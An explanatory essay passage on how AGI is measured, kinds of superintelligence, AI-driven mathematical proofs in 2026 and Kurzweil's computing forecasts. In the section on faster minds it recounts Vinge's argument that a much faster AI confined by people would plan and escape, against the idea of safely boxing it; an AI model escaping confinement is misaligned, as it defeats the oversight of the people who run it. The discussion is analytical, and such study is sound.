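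The total depends heavily on how you combine the ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes the use of a simple average because exceptional performance in one area can make up for having no ability in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the tenth root, would lower GPT-5's total from 57% to zero because one of its ten scores is zero. Neither figure is obviously right, since a system with no lasting memory is badly handicapped but not useless. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

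A high score would also reflect the range of tasks a system can do more than its capacity for transfer. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition treats breadth as covering all ten areas and does not require a system to cope with new conditions. This criticism is only partly fair, because the tests of on-the-spot reasoning use unfamiliar problems and the tests of memory storage require a system to keep learning. But together these tests make up only a fifth of the total, so a system could score 80% while failing both.

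### The argument against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel believe that no choice of weights would solve the problem. They deny that there is a single correct line from narrow AI through human-level AGI to superintelligence, which is how people often imagine the progress of AI. A curve of intelligence growing exponentially over time also needs such a line for its vertical axis.

One definition of intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. But there are an enormous number of possible goals and environments, and nobody has a neutral way to sort them into types or decide how much each type should count. General intelligence therefore varies by degree along a great many dimensions.

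An invented example with just three abilities shows the difficulty. System X is excellent at mathematics but has a poor memory, while system Y is more even:

| | Mathematics | Understanding images | Long-term memory | Total if mathematics counts for 60% and the others 20% each | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 95 | 60 | 40 | 77 | 65 |
| System Y | 70 | 85 | 60 | 71 | about 72 |

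With the first set of weights, X's total is 0.6 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 77, and X is more intelligent than Y. With equal weights, Y is more intelligent than X. If the other two abilities always count equally, X leads when mathematics makes up more than about 47% of the total weight. A research institute that needs a mathematician has good reason to prefer X, but that need doesn't make X more intelligent overall.

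Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to using humans as the standard. The standard keeps changing, since people regarded chess as a pinnacle of human intellect until computers mastered it. It also favors whatever humans happen to do well. Humans learn languages easily but have very little working memory and cannot sense electric fields in water, so a dolphin could devise a test that every human would fail.

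Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest that AI is "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. For example, changes to a picture too small for a person to notice can cause an image-recognition program to mislabel it. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which fool humans without showing that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test does not show that a machine has the other abilities that usually go with a high score in people. They propose dropping the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence.

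That goes further than their argument supports. A system Z that scored 96, 86 and 61 would be better than X and Y at everything, so it would beat both whatever the weights. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would be ahead of people in the same way, although you would still have to decide which domains to include. An AGI score of 100% does not depend on the weights either. The argument is much more damaging to intermediate scores, such as GPT-5's 57%. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do think that a superintelligence of Bostrom's kind is unlikely, because machines built so differently from us will probably always be worse at something, but this is a prediction about machines that might be wrong.

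Defenders of a single scale can also appeal to the general factor, *g*, which many psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version of the theory with *g* at the top, broad abilities below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues compare overall intelligence to an engine's horsepower, which depends on many parts but is still a single quantity. If the abilities of AI systems also rise and fall together, researchers can estimate the weights from the data instead of choosing them. Pairs like X and Y, whose order depends on the weights, would then be rare.

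There is good evidence for this when comparing AI models with each other. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that many abilities correlate closely with the computing power used in training. GPT-5 also did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten parts of their test, so it ranks higher with any sensible weights. The research group Epoch AI rates models on a single scale of capability, on which GPT-4 scores 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162. The margin of error for each is only about three to five points, so Claude Fable 5 is clearly more capable.

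A factor that ranks models against one another might still be a poor guide to how they compare with people. Models tend to improve at many things together because larger training runs help with most of them, whereas human abilities go together for other reasons. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 visual tasks, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, despite being at the top of Epoch AI's scale that June. Three people are a small sample, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. A person with Fable 5's ability in mathematics and programming would not normally have such trouble counting shapes.

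### Simple tasks that the best models still fail

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) studied this unevenness in more recent models. They examined how models that could perform at gold-medal level in the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest for university students, could fail at tasks most people find trivial. One of their questions shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

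They built the exam in several steps:

1. They collected examples of elementary mistakes that people had shared on social media, added questions from other sources, and sorted the skills involved into 23 types.
2. They wrote new questions that each tested one skill.
3. They kept a question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries.
4. They also required each question to be easy to explain, easy for people to solve without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to fail.
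5. They made three variations of each question they used. The finished exam has 544 questions, in 136 families of four, and covers 20 types of skill.

Most AI tests count how often a model gets the right answer on a single try. By that measure, the best five of the 18 models tested scored between 96% and 98%. With four chances, these five succeeded on every family of questions. But when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and closely related questions, the five models' average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Across all 18 models, the difference between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

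Some of the drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The exam also overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers chose questions that models had already got wrong. The results still matter to anyone who relies on these systems, because a company can check a difficult proof carefully but is unlikely to check whether its software counted the mugs correctly.

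Across the exam, 73% of the top models' wrong answers involved visual perception, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a separate study of 24 models, found a similar pattern in 8,573 wrong answers to questions about pictures. In 53% of these, the model misperceived the picture, and in another 41% it failed to infer something the picture only implied. Only 5% were errors of abstract reasoning. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, which is more than random mistakes would produce. Because models tend to fail in the same way, a second model will often be a poor check on the first.

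## How a machine could exceed human intelligence

Kurzweil expects machines that match human intelligence to exceed it almost at once, because they would add human skills to the speed, exact memory and instant copying that computers already have. He often illustrated the advantage of copying with speech recognition, a field in which he had founded a company. His team spent years training one research computer by playing it recorded speech and correcting its mistakes. Afterward, anyone could load the finished program onto their own computer. People cannot copy skills this way, so each new surgeon, for example, has to train for years.

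Today's AI systems have some of these advantages. A company can run thousands of identical copies of a model it has trained. Models also recall more facts than any person, but GPT-5 scored zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests of storing new memories.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom noted that neurons work at a peak rate of about 200 cycles a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion, or ten million times as fast. This difference suggests that machines could become much faster than brains, but it doesn't show how fast a machine with human abilities would think. Billions of neurons work at the same time, and a computer may need an enormous number of cycles to do what they do together in one cycle.

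### Faster minds and better minds

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. The first, a weakly superhuman mind, is like a human mind but runs faster. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. In what felt like a couple of minutes to the masters, a prisoner would have almost four years to plan, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would escape. He was arguing against Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, who thought people could confine superhuman machines and safely use their results.

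Strong superhumanity requires a better kind of mind. Vinge found such a mind hard to describe, so he used an analogy. He asked whether a dog whose brain was greatly sped up would ever arrive at an idea that a person could have, even after the equivalent of a thousand years. He complained that many people who speculated about superintelligence imagined only the weak kind. He guessed that a strongly superhuman mind would have many highly capable parts that could exchange information much faster than people can by speaking or writing, and that it could copy and merge pieces of itself.

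Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence:

- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of a large number of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields.
- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

Speed superintelligence is what Vinge calls weak superhumanity. Quality superintelligence is close to his strong superhumanity, although his description of merging parts also partly resembles collective superintelligence. A collective does best on problems it can divide, so a thousand people can search a forest much faster than one person, but they would not write a better novel by each contributing a sentence.

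Bostrom explained quality superintelligence by comparing humans with other animals. Humans have a talent for complex language, and chimpanzees would not gain it by thinking faster or working in larger groups. There may be other talents that no human has. Bostrom also thought that any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, so the differences between them would matter most at first.

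### What speed could and could not change

The effect of speed is easy to calculate:

| Speed compared with a human | Time needed for a year of thought | Thinking time in one week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | About 37 days | 10 weeks |
| 1,000 times | About 9 hours | About 19 years |
| 1,000,000 times | About 32 seconds | About 19,000 years |

The machine in the last row could do more thinking in a week than one person could have done since the end of the last ice age. But most projects involve more than thinking. Faster thinking doesn't make cells divide faster, and it takes five years to learn whether patients survive for five years after a treatment. Engineers have to build factories before they can make a new kind of chip. People also have to read and approve proposals and decide whether to buy the product.

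Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, of which the researchers spend six thinking and four waiting for experiments and approvals. A machine that thought a million times faster would finish the thinking in about three minutes, but the drug would still take four years, so the whole project would be only two and a half times as fast. Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. If thinking makes up a fraction *f* of a project and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*) times faster. However large *s* is, the overall speedup never exceeds 1 / (1 − *f*).

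A fast thinker could also shorten some of the waiting. It might choose better experiments and so need fewer, or replace some with computer simulations. It could plan a thousand experiments and have laboratories run them at the same time. The law still applies to whatever waiting is left.

Fast minds would have trouble talking to one another over long distances. A signal traveling at the speed of light takes about a fifteenth of a second to get halfway around the Earth. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, that would feel like more than 18 hours.

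### Whether any mind could be better in kind

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any mind could be better than a human one in the way that a human mind is better than a dog's. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he based his argument on the universality of computers:

1. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another one can, if it has enough time and memory. An old laptop could do everything a supercomputer does, only much more slowly.
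2. Such a computer can simulate any physical object, including a brain.
3. People can create and understand explanations, and no explanation is beyond them in principle. Deutsch calls people "universal explainers".
4. A superhuman machine could therefore surpass people only in speed and memory, and people could use technology to catch up.

Vinge's comparison of dogs and humans is consistent with Deutsch's view that people are universal explainers and dogs are not. But Deutsch thinks there is no higher level for a mind to reach. Vinge's analogy depends on there being another step above humans, at least as large as the one from dogs to humans, and it provides no evidence that this step exists.

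The third claim is the weakest part of Deutsch's argument. The universality of computers is a mathematical result about which calculations a machine can carry out, and carrying out a calculation is different from understanding it. Given the program of a superhuman mind, plenty of paper and millions of years, a person could work out all of its answers by hand and understand them no better than Searle understood Chinese. If anything understood the answers, it would be the whole system of person, program and paper, not the person alone.

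So Deutsch needs a separate reason to believe that people can understand whatever a machine can. He argues that believing in things nobody could ever explain is no better than believing in the supernatural. That is a good argument against assuming that human understanding has limits, but it doesn't prove that there are none.

Universality also does not determine how many steps a computer takes to solve a problem. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, you could start at the beginning and check about 500,000 names on average. Or you could check the name in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the one you want, and repeat, which takes about 20 checks. Any computer can use either method. A mind with many efficient methods like the second could be much smarter than another with the same speed and memory.

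Deutsch could answer that people would learn the better methods, and they could certainly learn this one. But another method might require someone to weigh thousands of considerations at once, and people can hold only a few in mind at a time. Even if they wrote the rest down, they might not live long enough to work through them all.

Even if Deutsch is right, machines could transform the world through speed and numbers alone. His argument is a stronger objection to the claim that people could never understand a world made by superhuman minds.

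### Speed and scale in AI mathematics

Mathematics is the easiest place to look for superhuman thinking, because mathematicians rarely have to wait for experiments or factories and can check an answer without trusting whoever produced it. AI systems solved hundreds of long-standing problems in the last months of 2026, and some of these successes clearly came from speed or scale.

Anthropic used its AI model Claude to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Andrew Wiles had published the proof in 1995, so Claude did not need to discover why the theorem was true. Anthropic had expected the work to take several years, but TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* reports that Claude finished it in 11 days with only occasional human guidance. Copies of Claude working on separate parts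 proved about 30,300 smaller theorems along the way.

OpenAI used many AI agents at once to solve a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations that describe moving fluids can break down. Mynet's *Türk matematikçi Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann hipotezini çözdüğünü duyurdu* reports that, according to the company, about 10,000 agents worked together for 88 hours. One agent running day and night would need about a century to do that many hours of work. This resembles Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence, but his definition requires superhuman performance in many general fields, and this was one problem in mathematics.

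A machine can make many attempts at a problem and still fail to solve it. In August, Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Scientific American reports that it tried 650 ideas that did not work and had 60 other copies of Claude check its approaches. People did little except encourage it. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but proved a weaker result on the same subject, which Anthropic called an "unintended byproduct" of the request. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard saw no way for any of those methods to prove the hypothesis.

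### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function used to study how prime numbers are distributed. It states that certain points where this function equals zero all lie on a single line. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that they had worked on it for about six weeks. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

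Alpöge chose the approach, starting from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier setting. Stepanov had used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers, so Alpöge needed a substitute. In a simplified version of the problem, he found a chain of mathematical transformations that could serve as one, with each transformation imitating part of Stepanov's technique.

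Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be. For a weighted count of the primes up to a number *X*, the chain needs about √*X* transformations, so a count up to one million needs about a thousand. In a note quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge wrote that this answer would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He said there had been dozens of such moments and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* adds that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

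Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a news report in which the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". A jockey steers for the whole race, but Alpöge could not fully follow the later steps, so the comparison fits the start of the work better than the end.

The length of the AI-led proof is weak evidence of a superhuman mind, because most of it was unnecessary. The original would take more than 20 years to read at one line every ten seconds for 40 hours a week. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that a team compressed it to about 76,000 lines, which would take just over five weeks at the same rate. Understanding the proof will take longer, but its length does not put it permanently beyond people.

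Whether the proof shows quality depends on whether its ideas are new. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes a March interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Maynard thinks it is too early to say how much of the proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much uses existing techniques. In the same article, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating compared the proof with OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's model had combined many ideas that people had already toyed with. At first glance, Keating thought that Claude and Alpöge's ingredients were completely different.

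For comparison, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished proof of more than 900 pages on the same day, after working on it for almost 12 years without AI. His former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad, called it credible and saw no major gaps, though Masullo says it is not fit to submit. If his proof holds up, one person could solve the problem with enough time, and the most obvious difference is speed, since 12 years is about a hundred times as long as six weeks.

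However, Masullo's approach is completely different, so his work does not show that people would soon have found Claude and Alpöge's proof. Brian Conrey, a leading expert on the hypothesis, doubted that anyone had been close to finding that proof. But he expected there to be simpler ways to prove the hypothesis, according to NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece. Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann Hipotezi'ni çözdüğünü duyurdu* (2026).

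The proof is good evidence that a machine can work at superhuman speed and on an enormous scale. Its ideas may also turn out to be better than people's, but mathematicians have to understand them before they can judge. Waiting for them to do this is the slow part of the project.

### The invariant subspace counterexample

Anthropic released another result on December 2, and people contributed much less to this one. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that Anthropic credits the work to an internal Claude model, while its researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. Go Check Yourself reran the Lean proof through three separate checking programs, and all three accepted it.

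The problem concerns operators, which are rules for moving every point in a space. If you rotate ordinary space around a vertical axis, for example, points on the axis stay on it, and points in the horizontal plane through the origin stay in that plane. Mathematicians call the axis and the plane invariant subspaces. They had asked for decades whether every well-behaved operator on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space, must have a closed invariant subspace larger than a single point and smaller than the whole space. (Closed means roughly that the subspace contains its own limits.) Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator without one.

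Claude built the operator out of larger and larger finite-dimensional pieces. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) explains that these use nilpotent operators, which turn every vector into zero if you apply them enough times. A simple one moves each number in a list one place along and drops the last. Claude linked the pieces, with small adjustments at each stage, and took the limit to get an operator on the infinite-dimensional space.

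In July, Alpöge announced that Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials. A skeptic might attribute the result to search. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was unimpressed, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*. There are a great many polynomials, and machines can check them more easily than people can.

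This objection is weaker for the invariant subspace problem. You can confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with a routine calculation, but to show that an operator has no invariant subspace, you have to rule out infinitely many candidates, which requires an argument. Claude may still have found that argument only after many failed attempts, as it did in August with its weaker result on the Riemann hypothesis.

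Length cannot explain the result either, because the files Anthropic released contain only 3,753 lines of Lean. Specialists had missed this short argument for decades, though Claude did have some human work to build on. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read constructed operators of this kind on other infinite-dimensional spaces, but their results left the question open for Hilbert spaces. In 2023 Enflo, one of the leading experts, released a paper claiming the opposite of what Claude later proved.

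This is the better evidence of quality, at least in one field. It does not refute Deutsch, because a machine can be much better than people at finding ideas even if people can understand every idea it finds. People can follow this argument now that they have it, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea soon published a step-by-step explanation of how the construction works.

### Why there is no agreed threshold

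Nobody has established how intelligent a machine must be to bring about the Singularity. Vinge regarded superhuman intelligence as essential, but he did not say how many abilities had to be superhuman, so people who rank abilities differently can disagree about which machines qualify. Good's stricter standard covered every intellectual activity, and today's models do not meet it. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

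Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He compared the proof to a company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which would be alarming but below the roughly 90% that weapons need.

Other definitions, such as Kurzweil's, are based on the pace of change. They depend on how much difference the machines make, so a brilliant machine would not count if laboratories, companies and governments were too slow to use it. Mathematics has already changed very quickly, but nobody has said how fast the rest of life must change, or for how long, to meet them.

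A third standard is unpredictability, which Vinge described as "an opaque wall across the future". The Riemann proof did surprise forecasters. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus predicted a proof in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement its estimate was 2035. Tao had suggested 2050 35 days before the announcement.

But they were wrong only about the date. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so the answer itself was no surprise. Vinge expected people to be unable to foresee what would happen at all. Predictability also depends on who is predicting. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he won $200.

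## Kurzweil's forecast from computing trends and merging with machines

Ray Kurzweil bases his date for the Singularity, 2045, on the falling price of computation. In 2005 he wrote that AI would also redesign itself in faster and faster cycles, but he does not include these cycles when calculating the date. He assumes that computers will keep getting cheaper and that researchers will learn how to program them to think. He then expects people to connect the machines to their brains.

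### The law of accelerating returns

According to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, information technologies improve exponentially because people use each generation to build the next. For example, engineers design new chips with software that runs on existing ones. In Spicer's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil compared this to biological evolution, in which each new capability helps to produce the next. He thinks even scientists underestimate the results because they expect linear progress, in which 30 steps of one add up to only 30, while 30 doublings multiply a quantity by more than a billion.

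His main evidence is the amount of computation a dollar can buy, which he has traced back to the electromechanical machines that processed the 1890 US census. That amount had grown about a trillionfold by 2009, and he could see no effect of the Great Depression or either world war on the trend. The growth came from five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Engineers made vacuum tubes smaller every year until they could not shrink them further and still keep the vacuum, and then transistors took over. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected it to end around 2020 and three-dimensional molecular circuits to take over.

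Critics object that exponential growth never lasts. A technology usually follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. Kurzweil agrees that each technology does this, but replies that a new one takes over when progress in the old one slows. He also thinks the physical limits of computing are far away, since by his estimate a cubic inch of carbon nanotube circuits would be about 100 million times as powerful as a human brain.

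The history of computing partly supports this reply. Companies have a strong reason to look for a replacement when chips stop improving, but they may not find one in time. *Halfway to the Singularity* makes the related objection that few trends keep the same pace for 20 years.

Kurzweil's own figures show a slowdown. In 2005 he wrote that the price-performance of information technology was doubling about every year. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar in 2023 bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, and gives a doubling time of about 16 months. Yearly doubling over that period would have produced a gain of about 260,000 times. Kurzweil writes that "we have kept on schedule", but the gain was less than a twentieth of what the earlier rate implied.

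He applies the law to biology too, because genes carry information. The cost of reading a person's genome has fallen by about 99.997%. The law has worked much less well for what people hoped to do with that information. In 2005, he predicted that biotechnology would let doctors overcome most major diseases in the 2010s, but heart disease and cancer still kill millions of people a year.

Kurzweil also claims that progress as a whole is accelerating. Stone tools, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years to spread. The printing press took about two centuries, and the telephone took half a century to reach a quarter of the population. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated that the rate of major changes doubles every decade, so that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each decade at the speed it reaches by its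 end gives roughly this figure, since 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 15,000.

This claim depends on which milestones you choose. People remember recent inventions better than ancient ones, so almost any list of great events will be crowded toward the present. Kurzweil replied by plotting 15 lists, including ones from Encyclopaedia Britannica and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same acceleration in them. This answers the charge that he picked events to suit his theory, but it does not remove the bias toward recent events, because the people who made the other lists were also looking back from the present. Kurzweil's 2045 date does not depend on the milestones, since he calculated it from the price of computation.

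### How Kurzweil calculates 2045

Kurzweil estimates that a machine would need to do about 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) calculations a second to do what a human brain does. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument from the book. With the arithmetic filled in, it runs as follows:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second, or about ten brains' worth.
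2. The world was spending more than $10¹¹ a year on computation in 2005, and will spend $10¹² (a trillion dollars) a year by 2030.
3. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000. The world will therefore add 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations a second of new capacity each year.
4. Ten billion human brains also have a capacity of 10¹⁶ × 10¹⁰ = 10²⁶. In the early 2030s, one year's new computers will therefore match all of humanity.
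5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations a second. At the same spending, a year's new computers will have a capacity of 10³⁵, a billion times that of all human brains.

Kurzweil thinks the expansion of intelligence in the early 2030s will not yet be profound enough to count as the Singularity. AI Impacts points out that he gives no clear reason why matching humanity's intelligence would be too little and exceeding it a billion times would be the right amount. The billionfold figure makes more sense as an upper bound, a point by which something drastic should already have happened. AI Impacts also notes that he counts the computers built each year rather than the total in use, though this makes little difference if computers last only a few years.

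Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power has a fairly small effect on his forecast date. If a brain actually needs 10¹⁹ calculations a second, 1,000 times his figure, computation per dollar would have to grow another 1,000-fold to reach the same threshold, which takes about ten doublings. If it doubles every year, the date moves from 2045 to 2055. If it doubles every 16 months, the date moves to about 2058.

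The doubling time matters much more. Between steps 1 and 5, the amount of computation that $1,000 buys rises a billionfold, which takes 30 doublings. For all 30 to happen between about 2032 and 2045, that amount would have to double every five months.

| Doubling time | Delay if the brain needs 1,000 times as much computation | Time for a billionfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | About 4 years | About 12 years |
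| 12 months | About 10 years | About 30 years |
| 16 months | About 13 years | About 40 years |

Kurzweil expected the doubling time to shrink, as it does in a growth equation he gave. He called this "double" exponential growth, meaning that the rate of growth also grows exponentially. But by his own figures, the doubling time has lengthened since 2005. At 16 months per doubling, $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ calculations a second until about 2072. Elsewhere he gave a higher figure for 2030, with $1,000 buying the power of 1,000 brains. Growth from that figure at the same rate would reach 10²⁶ in about 2061.

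Computing power has also fallen short of an earlier target. In the 2009 interview, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2019. Nvidia's RTX 3090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2020 for $1,499, could do about 3.6 × 10¹³ standard 32-bit calculations a second. Per dollar, that is about one four-hundredth of his forecast. The gap is much smaller if you count the less precise calculations that AI programs often use.

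If the present trend in prices continues, computing will reach Kurzweil's threshold decades later than he calculated. A Singularity could still happen by 2045, since much less machine intelligence might be enough to cause one.

### Whether software keeps up with hardware

Kurzweil agrees that a computer as powerful as a brain still needs a program that can think, and calls powerful hardware "necessary but not sufficient". In 2005 he expected researchers to get the software by studying the brain. The resolution of brain scanners and the amount of data from them were doubling every year, and researchers had already modeled a couple of dozen regions of the brain. He thought they would have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* lists his forecast that computers would simulate an entire human brain in 2025.

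Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, doubted that understanding of the brain would grow so quickly. He argued that the brain would prove more complicated the more closely scientists looked at it, which he called the "complexity brake". Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must be fairly simple, because the genome that guides its growth would fit into about 50 million bytes after compression. This reply is weak because the consequences of short instructions can be very hard to work out. Chess players, for example, have spent centuries learning what follows from rules that fit on a page.

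Allen was closer to the truth about the brain, since neuroscientists still have no working model of a whole one. But AI developers have made enormous progress with a method that does not require understanding how people think.

Kurzweil had favored this method, connectionism, since the 1960s. In a connectionist program, or neural network, many simple units pass numbers to one another, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network gives good answers. The main alternative was to write down an expert's knowledge as rules. Kurzweil explains that rules can interact in any combination, so ten rules have 1,023 possible points of failure and 100 rules have more than 10³⁰. Eventually, each rule added to fix one mistake tends to cause more than one new one.

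Training a large network takes a huge amount of computation, so cheaper hardware helped produce the software. Cheaper hardware can also make old software more useful. Kurzweil gives the example of a 1959 program that built proofs by combining basic axioms. With ten choices at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible proofs. A computer of that time, doing 100,000 operations a second, would have taken about 32 million years to try them all at one operation each. A virtual machine that Google rented out in 2023 would have taken about four seconds.

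The objection from software is therefore weaker than it was in 2005, though people still had to invent the right kinds of network and training, and we cannot predict from hardware prices when they will make the next such invention. AI Impacts noted that Kurzweil said software would improve quickly but never compared its rate of improvement with that of hardware to show that it would be ready in time.

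### The 2029 forecast and the Turing test wager

Kurzweil separately forecasts that AI will reach human level by 2029, a date he gave in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and has not changed. In 2005 he called human-level machines "just the precursor" to the Singularity. He could be right about 2029 and wrong about 2045, for example if machines match people but nobody finds a good way to connect them to brains.

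The 2029 date used to look extreme. Kurzweil cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts' combined forecast for human-level AI was around 2060. He reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their estimates from the 2040s or 2050s to 2029 by May 2022, and later to as early as 2026.

He chose the Turing test as the measure, and in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass it by the end of 2029. The loser gives $20,000 to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules:

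1. A committee chooses three judges, along with three people who compete against one computer. One committee member represents Kurzweil, one represents Kapor, and those two choose the third.
2. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours of interviews.
3. The computer and the people may all invent stories about their lives.
4. Each judge decides whether each candidate is human. The computer has to fool at least two of the three judges.
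5. Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

The rules also bar the human competitors from using AI.

Kurzweil has been strict about what counts as passing the Turing test. In 2014, contest organizers announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil tried the chatbot, found it lacking and posted the conversation. He did not claim victory, and he expected a long period of doubtful claims.

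The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen produced a much stronger result in 2025, described in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026). A judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who knew internet slang, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Without that instruction, they picked it 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

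| | Kurzweil and Kapor's wager | Jones and Bergen's experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two hours with each candidate | 5 minutes for two conversations at once, later 15 |
| Judges | Three people chosen by the committee | University students and online volunteers |
| Human competitors | Three | One |
| Judges' task | Label and rank all four candidates | Pick the human from a pair |

The extra time in the wager might expose a machine that can imitate a person only briefly. Jones and Bergen tested this with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, the same rate as in the five-minute version, so the extra ten minutes did not help them recognize that model. But the wager's two hours are much longer, and most of the judges in the study spent their time on small talk. Kapor's representative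 would presumably look for judges who know how AI systems tend to fail.

The studies show that machines can pass a short Turing test with ordinary judges. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model has now passed a three-party test in Finland too. These results do not settle the wager. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) have given an 85% chance that a machine will pass under the question's rules before 2030.

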